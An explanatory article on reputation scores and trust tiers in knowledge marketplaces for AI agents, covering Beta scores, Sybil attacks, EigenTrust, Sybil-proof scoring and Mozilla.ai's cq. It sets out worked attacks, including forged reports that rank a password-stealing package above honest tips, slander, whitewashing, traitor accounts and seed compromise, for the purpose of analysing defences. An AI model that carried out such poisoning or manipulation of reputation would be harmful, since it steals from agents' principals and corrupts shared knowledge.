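# Trust tiers and reputation scores in agent knowledge marketplaces: poisoning, Sybil attacks and defences

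## How agents decide whom and what to believe, and how that is attacked

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works towards a goal by planning, using a tool, checking the result and trying again. Much of the information it needs was not in the model's training data, such as whether a service is down this week or which setting fixes a particular error. Developers have therefore begun to build knowledge marketplaces, which are shared stores and registries, paid or free, where agents and their owners publish tips, documents, skills (packaged instructions for a task) and services for other agents to use. Each item is called an entry. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) puts the contents of two such collections at millions of skills and thousands of tool servers.

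Most of these entries come from strangers, and an agent with access to its owner's passwords and money may act on one within seconds. Marketplaces use reputation scores and trust tiers to help agents choose. A reputation score is a number, computed from past behaviour or other parties' feedback, used to predict whether an agent or an entry is reliable. A trust tier is a named level, granted when some condition is met, that sets what an agent may do or how far an entry may spread. Neither device is new. Auction sites such as eBay were the first websites to score their users, and *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management* (Yu and Singh, 2002) described software agents that ask one another about strangers on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation behind an agent.

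### One error, three strangers

Suppose a company's agent fetches invoices from a supplier every night. One night the connection fails with the message "certificate verify failed", which means the agent's machine could not confirm the identity of the supplier's server. The agent searches a shared store for the message and gets three entries.

The first tip is to downgrade the connection library to version 2. The tip's author has a long and excellent record. The second is to update the machine's list of trusted certificates. Its author has posted little, but eight of the ten agents that tried the tip reported that it worked. The third recommends a small package that repairs certificates automatically. An account created yesterday posted it, and nobody has reported on it yet.

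Scores and tiers affect which entries an agent sees before it compares any of them. The agent may search its own notes first, then its company's store, and only then the public one, so how widely an entry may be shared determines whether the agent sees it. The store may also hide entries with too little evidence behind them. Cairn, the reputation platform that Chard and colleagues built, leaves anything below a set level of confidence out of its recommendations, though an agent that asks about a specific item still gets that item's score.

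The agent, or the store on its behalf, then ranks the entries by combining how well each one matches the error message, its author's record and its own record. There is no single correct formula for this. In ERC-8004, an open registry of feedback on agents, the contract computes no official score, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that whoever reads the feedback chooses how to turn it into a "score". In this example, the agent ranks by the entries' own results and puts the update first.

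Before acting, the agent applies its owner's rules about risk. Refreshing a certificate list is easy to undo, so ten reports from strangers may be enough. Installing an unknown package on a machine that holds passwords should require more. The agent refreshes the list, the invoices arrive, and it reports a success. The store then decides how much weight to give that report, which may depend on the reporter's standing, whether anyone has checked its identity, and whether it tried the tip. Cairn's written guidance, for example, gives full weight to a rating based on direct use and half weight to one based on inspection alone.

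### A good author can have a bad entry

*Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) separates the quality of a resource from the reliability of the other party in a transaction. The downgrade tip shows why a marketplace needs to assess both. Its author is honest and competent, and the advice was right when it appeared. Twelve agents used it and reported success. Then the supplier changed its server, and the last four agents to try the old library all failed. The author's score remains excellent because it rests on dozens of other tips, so a ranking by contributor would put the stale advice first.

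The entry's own record does better here, but only if the scoring takes the order of the reports into account. Twelve successes followed by four failures still give a 75% success rate, even though the last four reports show that the tip no longer works.

Contributor scores are still useful for new entries, which have no record of their own, so the author's history is the only evidence available. That history only predicts the entry's quality, so the marketplace should give it less weight as reports on the entry come in. It also matters what the score measures. At least on Moltbook, a social network for agents, popularity was nearly useless as a guide to quality. Chard and colleagues had a language model grade three comments from each of 5,000 agents there, and the correlation between the grades and the site's karma points was 0.02. Three comments per agent is a small sample and the grader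 is itself a model, but a second model's grades for 3,306 of the comments largely agreed with the first's.

### Four things that people call a tier

The word "tier" causes trouble because designers attach it to four different things.

Agents can decide whom to believe partly by the contributor's standing. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) describes systems that sort participants into predefined levels and give each level different permissions. For example, a newcomer might be allowed to post tips, while only established accounts may vote on them.

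Trust can also depend on the strength of the identity check. With no check, an account is just a cryptographic key that anyone can generate for free. For a stronger check, the operator may ask for a phone number, a payment card or a state document. This can show who is behind an account, but a verified person can still post bad advice. Yu and Singh argue that knowing a party's identity gives no reason to expect it to act in one's interest.

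A tier can also describe an entry's reach, which may be one agent's private notes, an organisation's store or the public store. Chard and colleagues use the same three scopes for agent memory and distinguish them by the trust between contributors. Colleagues inside a company answer to the same managers, while contributors to a public store share no such authority. Moving an entry from the company's store to the public one therefore changes who it may mislead, and moving one the other way brings a stranger's claim into the company.

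Finally, some tiers require an agent to have stronger evidence when the stakes are higher. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that organisations write down which outside parties their agents may deal with, at what stakes and after what verification. In the invoice example, a reversible setting might need a few good reports, and a package with access to passwords might need a code review and a human's approval.

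Standing and identity checks apply to an account, reach describes how widely an entry is shared, and the evidence needed depends on the decision an agent is making. Confusing these is dangerous because a "verified" account may only have a confirmed phone number, and an entry may be "public" only because nobody stopped it from spreading.

### The Beta reputation score

A simple and durable way to turn reports into a number comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*:

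score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

The formula estimates each entry's unknown chance of working. Before any reports, it treats every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Reports change this to a beta distribution with parameters good + 1 and bad + 1, and the score is the average of that distribution. This is equivalent to starting every entry with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a new entry scores 1/2 and a single lucky report raises it only to 2/3.

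The update tip, with eight good reports and two bad, scores 9/12, or 0.75. If the owner of the package tip invents eight good reports, that tip scores 9/10, or 0.9, and goes to the top. Even three invented reports would be enough, giving it 4/5, or 0.8. The forged record beats the honest one because real use produces some failures, which the owner can leave out of invented reports.

Cairn modifies this score by pulling it back towards 0.5 when there is little evidence. It does this with a confidence value of n/(n + 3), where n is the amount of evidence. The table shows the results of both formulas for the example, assuming that all reports arrived at the same moment with full weight.

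| Entry | Good | Bad | Beta score | With Cairn's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package tip, no reports | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Update tip | 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Package tip, three invented reports | 3 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Package tip, five invented reports | 5 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Package tip, eight invented reports | 8 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

So the correction raises the number of forged reports needed to reach first place from three to five, which is only a small improvement if reports are free to submit.

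Jøsang and Ismail include a forgetting factor that gives old feedback less weight, and in Cairn the weight of a report halves every three days. This helps against stale advice such as the downgrade, but an honest record then needs constant renewal, while an attacker can file new forgeries whenever they are useful.

The underlying weakness is the assumption that raters are independent. Jøsang and Ismail add up feedback from different sources, which they acknowledge is valid only if the sources are independent, so that no opinion counts twice. Their formula cannot check this. Chard and colleagues simulated what happens when some agents lie by giving every peer a zero. While the liars were a minority, the scorer wrongly flagged almost no honest agents, but when they were nearly as numerous as the honest agents, it flagged nearly all of the honest ones. The scorer therefore depends on most raters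 being honest, and an attacker who can create raters at will can outnumber the honest ones.

Ranking can also make errors harder to correct. In the same simulations, agents that chose peers at random detected the persistent liars with an F1 of 1.00, the maximum on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Agents that chose in proportion to peers' scores reached 0.94. When agents refused to deal with any peer below a fixed score and level of confidence, F1 fell to 0.07, because no agent used the doubtful peers and so none produced the evidence against them.

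### The Sybil attack

In a Sybil attack, one principal uses many seemingly independent identities to gain influence. The term comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which is about peer-to-peer networks. These networks copied files or computations across several machines to limit the harm any one bad machine could do. This protection fails if one machine is posing as several.

Douceur asks how a participant could tell that two identities on a network belong to different parties. The participant can rely on a trusted authority, test the identities itself, or accept the word of identities it has already admitted. He argues that without the authority, the other two methods fail, even if every message arrives and cryptography works.

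A direct test of whether identities belong to separate parties sets them a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving many computational puzzles within a time limit. But a party with a hundred times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as a hundred participants. The tests must also happen simultaneously, because otherwise an attacker can use the same computer to pass them one after another under any number of names.

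Vouching works no better, because if admission takes ten vouchers, an attacker that gets ten identities admitted can use them to vouch for any number of others. When honest participants admit newcomers at different times, even a weak attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten, so a network of 1,000 honest participants would admit 100 false identities. Preventing these attacks would require nearly equal resources for everyone, simultaneous systemwide testing of all identities, and more required vouchers than there are failures in the system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic at large scale. The requirement for nearly equal resources looks especially unrealistic for agents, since anyone with money can rent more computing power.

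The result still allows a marketplace to make false identities expensive. It does not solve the problem for marketplaces that do have an authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for the authority to ensure that each party gets only one identity. Reid and colleagues suggest state documents, phone numbers or payment cards, but concede that such checks are hard to scale. They also want each agent tied visibly to its principal, so that eight endorsements from one owner no longer look like eight opinions. Agents are far from this today. On Moltbook, security researchers report that they could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Owning many agents is not itself an attack, but it makes the number of agents a poor measure of how many independent witnesses there are.

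A marketplace could instead give more weight to feedback from reputable accounts, as Jøsang and Ismail propose. But an attacker can build up the reputations of forged accounts by having them praise one another first, so the marketplace still has to decide which accounts to trust initially. EigenTrust, an early scoring algorithm for file-sharing networks, was one attempt to solve this problem.

### Poisoning, whitewashing and the trusted traitor

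Poisoning means placing false or harmful content where other agents will retrieve it and act on it. Suppose the package in the example repairs the connection but also sends the machine's passwords to its author. The author uses a Sybil attack to get this poisoned entry to the top, opening eight accounts that each report a success with the package and a failure with the update. The package's score rises to 0.9. The update now has eight good reports and ten bad ones, so its score is 0.45, lower than that of an entry nobody has tried. Hoffman and colleagues call raising one's own score self-promotion and lowering someone else's slander.

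From then on, honest agents help the attacker. They install the package, see the invoices arrive and truthfully report that it worked. If the store records only whether the error went away, the harmful entry will accumulate genuine positive reports and could stay in place even after every forged report is deleted.

Once victims notice, the author can turn to whitewashing, which means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Under the Beta score, an account with two good reports and eight bad has 0.25 and a new account has 0.5, so any account below 0.5 gains by starting again. Yu and Singh warn against treating a bad reputation and no reputation alike, and Cairn accordingly reports an unrated agent as 0.5 with zero confidence. But caution towards newcomers also disadvantages honest ones. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models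 strangers who meet at random and can change names freely. It proves that, once a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation than one in which all newcomers are treated poorly at first. An entry fee would allow people to trust newcomers, but it would shut out those who cannot afford it. The paper also proposes an anonymous identifier that each person can obtain only once per community, though enforcing that limit again requires the kind of authority Douceur described.

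A bad actor can sometimes get another chance without changing its name. In the simulations by Chard and colleagues, agents that the scorer had caught received little traffic, and their bad ratings faded with age. Other agents then tried them again and had to catch them again.

An attacker can also poison the marketplace with one identity and no forged reports, by posting good tips for months and then a harmful one. Hoffman and colleagues call such participants traitors, and Yu (2008) observes in *SybilGuard* that the damage from the eventual attack can far exceed the value of the earlier good behaviour. Limiting each person to one account doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker needs only one. An account with 98 good reports and no bad ones has a plain Beta score of 0.99. After ten victims complain, its score is still 0.90, the same as the package got from eight forged reports. Forgetting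 old reports faster would lower the account's score sooner, but it would also sooner clear the records of agents that were caught.

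## EigenTrust and the limits of Sybil-proof scoring

File-sharing networks had to deal with fake positive ratings two decades before agent marketplaces did. Each user's machine, called a peer, downloaded files directly from strangers' machines, and many of the files were fake. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed scoring peers instead of files, because a malicious peer that stays on the network can keep producing fakes. In EigenTrust, a rating counts for more if it comes from a high-scoring peer, and all trust starts from a few seeds, which are identities that the designers trust from the beginning.

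### From downloads to scores

EigenTrust begins with each peer's own experience. Peer i takes the number of good downloads it has had from peer j and subtracts the number of bad ones:

s(i,j) = good downloads − bad downloads

It then sets any negative rating to zero and divides each rating by the sum of all its ratings:

c(i,j) = max(s(i,j), 0) / sum over all k of max(s(i,k), 0)

After the division, each peer's ratings sum to one, so a malicious peer gains nothing by giving its accomplice a rating of a million. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that both operations discard information. A peer that sent i ten fakes gets the same zero as a peer i has never met, and two suppliers that each get a rating of one half from i may both be excellent or both be mediocre. If i has no positive ratings to give, all its trust goes to the seeds.

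The algorithm then gives each peer a score t by adding up the praise it receives, weighted by the scores of the peers that give it. Those scores depend on other scores in turn, so the calculation starts with all trust at the seeds and repeats the same multiplication until the numbers settle. In every round a fixed share ε of all trust goes back to the seeds:

new t(j) = (1 − ε) × [sum over all i of c(i,j) × old t(i)] + ε × p(j)

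Here p(j) is 1/k if j is one of k seeds, and 0 otherwise. The scores add up to 1. A peer's score is the share of time a random walker spends there. At each step, the walker jumps back to a seed with probability ε, and otherwise moves to a peer chosen in proportion to the current peer's ratings. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, uses the same idea. The EigenTrust paper gives no value for ε, so the examples below use 0.15, a common value for PageRank.

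The calculation is quick. In a simulation with 1,000 peers, the scores stopped changing noticeably after fewer than ten rounds. In a network without a central server, a peer could lie about its own score, so EigenTrust has several other peers compute it and takes a majority vote. A marketplace that runs its own server can skip this step.

### Five peers by hand

An example network has one seed S, two honest peers A and B, and a malicious peer M that has created a Sybil N.

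| Rater | Downloads | Net ratings | Praise after clipping and division |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | A: 7 good, 1 bad; B: 2 good; M: 1 good, 4 bad | A 6, B 2, M −3 | A 0.75, B 0.25 |
| A | S: 3 good; B: 4 good, 1 bad | S 3, B 3 | S 0.5, B 0.5 |
| B | A: 2 good; M: 2 good | A 2, M 2 | A 0.5, M 0.5 |
| M | None (invented praise) | N 1 | N 1 |
| N | None (invented praise) | M 1 | M 1 |

In the first round, S passes on 85% of its trust. A gets 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.6375, B gets 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125, and the remaining 0.15 returns to S. In the second round, B gives half of its praise to M, which receives 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.2125 = 0.090. M passes this on to N in the third round, and N sends it back in the fourth.

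| Peer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (seed) | 1 | 0.150 | 0.421 | 0.229 | 0.241 |
| A | 0 | 0.638 | 0.186 | 0.397 | 0.214 |
| B | 0 | 0.213 | 0.303 | 0.168 | 0.142 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.129 | 0.218 |
| N (Sybil) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.185 |

M ranks second, ahead of both A and B, only because it served B two good files. Four of the five files the seed downloaded from M were fake, but this affects M's score no more than if the seed had never downloaded from it.

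It would be worse without ε. Trust would leak from B to M in every round and never come back, so M and N would eventually hold all of it. The share that returns to the seeds puts a ceiling on this, and the ceiling follows from the update rule. Let I be the trust that reaches the group from outside, meaning each outside peer's score times the part of its praise that goes to the group. Let T be the group's total score. If the members rate only each other, then

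T = (1 − ε)(I + T), which gives T = (1 − ε) I / ε

At ε = 0.15, this is about 5.7 I. In the example, I is half of B's score, or 0.071, so T is 0.403, which is the combined score of M and N. A group that also rates outsiders has a lower combined score.

The formula does not include the number of identities. If M created a thousand Sybils instead of one, they would share the same 0.403, provided no honest peer started rating the new ones well. A group that no outsider has ever rated well scores zero, however large it is. Under the Beta score, by contrast, eight invented accounts were enough to put a harmful package at the top.

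### What the simulations tested

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on a simulated network of 63 good peers, three of them seeds. They added malicious peers, up to 70% of the network, and linked them to the best-connected peers so that they would receive as many requests as possible. The good peers also sent a bad file by mistake 5% of the time.

EigenTrust worked very well when the malicious peers always sent fakes and praised one another in a closed chain. With 40% of the network malicious, around 87% of downloads were fake if peers picked their sources at random, compared with about 10% under EigenTrust. Much of that 10% came from the good peers' own mistakes. Without the seeds, the chain greatly raised the colluders' scores. The seeds were so effective here because peers that send only fakes get no praise from outside the group, so I in the formula above is zero and the group has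 nothing to multiply.

In a network of 53 good peers and 20 malicious ones, the malicious peers did the most damage when half the files they sent were genuine. At that point, 28% of all downloads were fake. The EigenTrust paper argues that this strategy isn't worthwhile for the attacker, because beyond about 20% genuine files, each further increase requires more extra good uploads than it adds bad ones. That may hold for an attacker who wants to flood a network with junk, but it is less reassuring when the attacker needs only one theft to succeed and can write good tips with almost no effort.

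Malicious peers needed even fewer good uploads per fake download when they split the work. Some served only good files and gave all their positive ratings to accomplices that served only fakes. With about 500 good uploads, the two groups together got around 5,000 fake downloads, twice as many as malicious peers that each served a mix of good and bad files. EigenTrust still beat random choice in every split that the researchers tried. But the peers serving good files never do anything that would lower their own ratings, so more experience with them doesn't expose them. They are designed to violate EigenTrust's assumption that peers who are honest about files are also likely to be honest in their ratings.

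The results also depend on how easily victims recognise a fake. In the simulation, peers notice when they receive a fake and go to another source. The password-stealing package in the earlier invoice example repairs the connection as promised, so its victims would report success and add to I.

The EigenTrust paper acknowledges one attack it doesn't solve, in which a peer sends a virus in one request out of a hundred and the genuine file in the rest. After a hundred downloads, the peer's net rating is 98. Kamvar and colleagues thought this tolerable because people mostly used the networks of the time to trade media, and relatively few shared programs. Skills for AI agents often contain code, so this reasoning doesn't apply to a skill marketplace.

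### Why a symmetric score cannot be Sybil-proof

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, asked whether any scoring rule can guarantee that Sybils gain nothing, which is a stronger requirement than limiting their gain. In their model, participants have stated how much they trust one another, and a rule turns this fixed network of trust into scores. An attacker can add identities, have them rate each other in any way, and divide the trust it already receives among them, but it cannot make honest participants trust it more.

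*Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Loiseau, 2016), distinguishes two versions of "Sybil-proof" scoring. A rule is Sybil-proof by value if none of the attacker's identities can score higher than the attacker did alone. It is Sybil-proof by rank if none of them can outrank a participant that previously ranked above the attacker.

Cheng and Friedman prove that no symmetric rule is Sybil-proof, except the useless rule that gives everybody the same score. Traupman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explains that a rule is symmetric if scores stay the same when participants swap labels. Two participants in identical positions therefore get identical scores. Standard PageRank is symmetric, and so is a plain average of everyone's ratings. A designer might well require symmetry because it seems fair.

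An attacker can raise its rank under a symmetric scoring rule by copying the whole network. Suppose an attacker X ranks below Y. X creates a Sybil twin of every participant and has the twins rate one another exactly as the originals do. The network now consists of two identical halves with no links between them. Swapping every participant with its twin changes nothing, so a symmetric rule must give Y's twin the same score as Y. X controls that twin, so it now has an identity that scores as high as Y, without any new rating from an honest participant.

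This attack is plausible in an agent marketplace. The ratings on an open registry are public, and a script could reproduce them under new keys for the price of the registration fees. An attacker doesn't even need to copy all the ratings, because according to Loiseau, no symmetric rule is Sybil-proof by rank even against attackers that can add only one extra identity.

The proof assumes that identities are easy to create and that the scoring rule uses only the pattern of ratings. Charging for identities or checking documents undermines these assumptions without changing the rule. A designer who wants to fix the rule itself has to give up symmetry by giving some participants more weight than others from the start.

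### Measuring trust from a starting point

Cheng and Friedman describe a family of asymmetric rules that avoid this limit on Sybil-proof scoring. Each scores participants by the trust that can reach them from a starting point, which may be a seed or the participant seeking advice.

Maximum flow is one such rule. It treats each rating as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust, and scores a participant by how much water could reach it from the starting point. In the five-peer network, with the net ratings as widths and S as the start, A can receive 8 units (6 directly and 2 through B), B can receive 5, and M can receive 2. M can build pipes of any width among its Sybils, but all their water must come through the single pipe from B, which is 2 units wide. M therefore scores 2 with or without N, and stays behind A and B. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle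 to payments a buyer has already made.

Loiseau lists maximum flow as Sybil-proof by value but not by rank. An attacker can't raise its own flow, but it may be able to reduce a rival's and so overtake it. Suppose the attacker has a flow of 5 and the rival has 8, of which 5 comes through the attacker and 3 from elsewhere. The attacker can receive trust under one identity and give its ratings under a second one that nobody trusts. No trust then reaches the rival through the attacker, so the rival's flow falls to 3, below the attacker's 5.

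Scoring by the best single path also avoids this, and Loiseau's slides describe one such rule, PathRank, as Sybil-proof by both value and rank. If participants are ranked by the length of their shortest path from the start, anyone ahead of the attacker has a shortest path that doesn't run through the attacker, since a path that did would be longer than the attacker's own. The attacker can't hurt them by cutting links, and any extra identities it creates can only be further from the start than it is. However, the rule ignores how many separate paths lead to a participant, so someone with fifty satisfied customers may do no better than someone with a single well-placed customer.

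Both guarantees cover only the attacker's best identity, not how many identities it has. Under maximum flow, M could own a hundred Sybils that each score 2. This does no harm if an agent only wants the single best supplier. But in a vote weighted by score, the Sybils would have a combined weight of 200, and in a search that shows ten results, they could fill the page below A and B. EigenTrust handles this better than maximum flow because it limits the group's total score.

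### Is seeded EigenTrust Sybil-proof?

The seeds make EigenTrust asymmetric, because swapping a seed with an ordinary peer changes the scores. The theorem shows only that symmetric rules aren't Sybil-proof, so EigenTrust could be Sybil-proof, but having seeds doesn't guarantee it.

The five-peer network settles the matter. Remove N, so that M has nobody to praise and its trust goes back to the seed, and compare the results:

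| Peer | M alone | M with one Sybil |
|---|---|---|
| S (seed) | 0.366 | 0.241 |
| A | 0.325 | 0.214 |
| B | 0.216 | 0.142 |
| M | 0.092 | 0.218 |
| N (Sybil) | – | 0.185 |

Adding one Sybil moves M from last place to second and multiplies its score by 2.4, so seeded EigenTrust is not Sybil-proof by rank or by value.

The general size of the gain is easy to work out. Let e be the trust that arrives at M from honest peers in each round, after the seeds' share has come off. If M praises peers that never send any of it back, its score is just e. If M sends everything to a Sybil that returns everything, the trust comes back two steps later, reduced by (1 − ε) each time:

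t(M) = e + (1 − ε)² t(M), which gives t(M) = e / (1 − (1 − ε)²)

At ε = 0.15 this is 3.6 e. The gain in the example is smaller because, in the comparison case, M's trust went to the seed and some of it returned to M through B. Further Sybils add nothing to M's own score, since trust takes at least two steps to return if the system ignores self-ratings. So 3.6 is the most that M can gain this way.

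A designer can shrink both the individual gain and the group's ceiling by raising ε.

| ε | Most that a closed group can hold | Most that one peer gains through a Sybil |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 × I | 10.3 times |
| 0.15 | 5.7 × I | 3.6 times |
| 0.30 | 2.3 × I | 2.0 times |
| 0.50 | 1 × I | 1.3 times |

Raising ε makes the scores less informative. The walker takes (1 − ε)/ε steps on average between returns to a seed, which is 5.7 steps at ε = 0.15 and only one at ε = 0.5. At a high ε, the scores therefore mostly reflect the opinions of the seeds and the peers they deal with directly, and everyone else's experience hardly counts.

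The effect of a factor of 3.6 depends on how the marketplace uses the score. If agents choose suppliers at random in proportion to score, M gets several times the traffic it deserves, but the damage is limited. If every agent picks the top-ranked supplier, the same factor could easily put M first. Since the factor multiplies e, the easiest defence is probably to make e hard to get, for example by having reviewers test for hidden behaviour before they praise anything.

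The protocol in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) offers a different kind of guarantee, a limit on the damage that each malicious or incompetent user can do. The limit holds at the same time for every group of honest users, even if the groups have incompatible tastes. This is closer to what the victims care about, but the total damage can presumably still grow with the number of identities, so attackers who can easily create identities would remain a problem.

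### Who picks the seeds, and what if they are wrong?

EigenTrust's resistance to colluders depends entirely on its seeds. Kamvar and colleagues suggest using the first few peers to join, such as the network's designers, who have little reason to harm it. They want very few seeds, to keep malicious peers out of the set, and leave better ways of choosing seeds to later research.

The choice of seeds reintroduces an authority into a system that was meant to be self-policing. A company running a marketplace may not mind, since it already controls the server. But anyone who rejects a public registry's seeds has reason to reject its scores too. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) uses EigenTrust to weight agents' votes and suggests administrator-endorsed seeds. However, if an agent has given no positive ratings, the method divides that agent's trust equally among all agents, which can reward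 whoever owns the most of them.

A small set of seeds makes each one very powerful. If an attacker takes over one of k seeds and points all its praise at a closed group, that group receives ε/k directly in every round, and its total becomes

T = (1 − ε) I / ε + 1/k

With three seeds, as in the simulations, one compromised seed gives the attacker at least a third of the trust in the network, whatever the value of ε. With a hundred seeds, the minimum would be 1%, but someone would have to vet a hundred participants and keep their accounts secure for years. Using fewer seeds makes a compromise less likely but more damaging, and the paper's advice is based only on the first effect. In an agent marketplace, the seeds are also software accounts, which can change owners or be compromised by the same attacks as any other agent.

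Honest participants can score poorly even when all the seeds are sound. The ceiling of 5.7 I applies to any group that deals mainly with itself, including a community of honest specialists whose work the seeds have never needed. EigenTrust can't distinguish these specialists from M and N by the pattern of ratings alone. Letting each participant start from its own experience helps members of such a community, but then there is no single public score, and an agent with no history has no starting point.

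Newcomers begin at zero, the lowest possible score. This removes much of the incentive for whitewashing that exists under the Beta score, where a fresh account gets 0.5. But if peers always chose the highest score, no one would ever choose a newcomer. In a simulation of that rule with 20 good peers, one peer was on its way to serving nearly every request it could answer. Choosing peers with probability proportional to their scores spread the work far more evenly and blocked fakes just as well. Kamvar and colleagues therefore use that method, and reserve a 10% chance for peers with a score of zero.

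Sybils can exploit that 10%. An attacker can register thousands of peers, send one fake file from each when it is picked, and then replace that peer with a new one. The discarded peers have no reputation to lose, and the attacker's peers crowd the pool so that honest newcomers almost never get picked. The paper's remedy is to make each new peer solve a puzzle that a computer cannot, such as reading distorted text from an image. In a marketplace for AI agents, the honest newcomers are computers too, so the entry requirement would have to take some other form, such as a deposit or a check on the principal.

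## Mozilla.ai's cq: knowledge that gains confidence through use

Mozilla.ai, Mozilla's AI company, introduced cq, a knowledge marketplace for coding agents, in March 2026. In a blog post, *cq* (2026), the company promised that "knowledge earns trust through use, not authority". Unlike EigenTrust, which scores peers but not their files, cq scores entries and so far keeps no score for contributors. An entry starts with middling confidence, which rises when an agent reports that the entry worked and falls when an agent reports a fault.

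### One entry, from mistake to confirmation

Peter Wilson, an engineer at Mozilla.ai, announced cq with a real example. He had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write GitHub Actions files, which tell GitHub what to run automatically when a project's code changes. The agent often chose components several major versions out of date because its training data was old. Wilson told it about the problem, and it proposed a cq entry. Later, in a different project, an agent running on an OpenAI model searched cq before starting work, found the entry, looked up the current versions on GitHub and used them. It then confirmed the entry, which raised the entry's confidence.

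This is probably a better confirmation than most, because the second agent checked the facts at their source and ran on another company's model. But both agents seem to have been working for Wilson, so the store had input from only one principal.

The project calls an entry a knowledge unit, and the *Schema* page of its documentation defines the fields. Each entry needs an identifier, at least one subject tag and three short texts on what happened, why it matters and what to do. It can also include the programming languages it applies to, the contributor's name, its confidence, the number of confirmations, the date of the last one, and any flags. An agent that flags an entry has to mark it as stale, incorrect or duplicate. The example entry in the project's *Quickstart* is a warning that one of GitHub's interfaces returns a success code even when a request fails, so an agent should look for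 an error message in the reply.

Without a server, a proposed entry stays on the contributor's machine, where that person's agents can use it at once. On a team server, it waits in a queue until a person approves or rejects it. An independent code review, also titled *cq*, found that, as of May 2026, searches of the server return only approved entries.

### The confidence rule

A new entry has a confidence of 0.5. Each confirmation adds 0.1, each flag subtracts 0.15, and the result is kept between 0 and 1. A new entry therefore reaches the maximum after five confirmations, or zero after four flags. The table compares this with the Beta score, assuming that cq applies the limits after every report.

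| Reports, in order | Beta score | cq confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 confirmation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 5 confirmations | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 8 confirmations, then 2 flags | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 2 flags, then 8 confirmations | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 12 confirmations, then 4 flags | 0.72 | 0.40 |

The order of reports matters in cq because an entry at the maximum score of 1 gains nothing from further confirmations, while later flags still count in full. This helps with stale advice. The downgrade tip from the invoice example, with twelve successes followed by four failures, keeps a Beta score of 0.72 but drops to 0.40 in cq, below an entry that nobody has tried. However, an attacker can use the same rule to lower an entry that a thousand agents have confirmed to 0.40 with four flags. Five forged confirmations would also raise the password-stealing package to 1.

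A confidence of 0.7 also doesn't mean that an entry has a 70% chance of working. Confidence tends to rise as long as an entry gets more than three confirmations for every two flags, so an entry that fails a third of the agents reporting on it would still tend to gain confidence. The project's website, *Shared Knowledge for AI Coding Agents*, shows a sample search result marked "70%". If that entry started at 0.5, it could have reached 70% through two confirmations, or through eight confirmations followed by two flags.

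In the code the reviewer examined, cq ranks search results by relevance multiplied by confidence. Subject tag overlap accounts for 55% of relevance, and matches on language, framework and coding pattern account for 15% each. An entry with a confidence of 1 therefore outranks a new entry that matches the search almost twice as well. The contributor's agent chooses the tags, so an attacker can pick tags that match the searches they want to appear in.

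### Three levels of reach

*Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026), a draft proposal for the whole system, uses the same three levels of reach as Chard and colleagues: local, organisation and public. Wilson calls the public store the commons. An organisation's entries may mention its internal systems, but entries in the commons should contain nothing specific to one organisation.

Under the proposal, a company's entry has to pass two human reviews to reach the commons. A reviewer inside the company first checks its quality and removes private details. Reviewers for the commons then check that it is safe, useful to others and not vendor advertising. Someone who works alone can nominate a local entry directly, and an attacker would presumably use this route. Automated checks and a community review then replace the company's review, though the commons reviewers apply the same standards.

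The commons reviewers may accept an entry, reject it or merge it with others. For example, if three companies each report a different problem with payment messages that arrive twice, a reviewer could combine their reports into one general rule about checking for duplicates. Each company keeps its own entry whatever the reviewers decide.

Generalising an entry can weaken the evidence for it. In another of Wilson's illustrations, twelve agents in four teams confirm that an internal service needs a 15-second time limit during batch jobs, instead of the documented five. The version for the commons is that internal services may need three times their documented limit at peak load. All twelve confirmations concern one service, and nobody has tested the general claim.

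### What runs and what is planned

Mozilla.ai launched a hosted version of the store by May 2026. According to the launch post, *cq exchange*, users sign in with a GitHub or Google account, keep their own entries in private storage and can search the public commons for free. At launch, nobody outside Mozilla.ai could add or nominate entries for the commons. The company was still building a way for outsiders to contribute, which the documentation's *Introduction* still lists as planned. For now, strangers can't poison the commons by contributing to it.

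| Part of cq | State |
|---|---|
| Local store, searches, proposals, confirmations, flags and the confidence rule | Running |
| Team server with human approval | Running |
| Hosted exchange | Running, with a commons that only Mozilla.ai fills |
| Outside nominations to the commons, and shared storage for organisations on the exchange | Planned |
| Verified identities, reputation scores for contributors, detection of suspicious volumes | Design only in the reviewed code |
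| Counts of confirming organisations and model families, loss of confidence with age | In the design, with no fields for them in the schema |

The project's documents describe much more protection than the software provides. The *Architecture* page shows an automatic filter for personal data and malicious instructions when an agent proposes an entry. The code review found no call to such a filter when agents propose entries or search for them. It did find a safety check in an optional command that reviews a work session for lessons worth sharing, but the agent does this check itself by following written instructions, and its user then approves or rejects each lesson.

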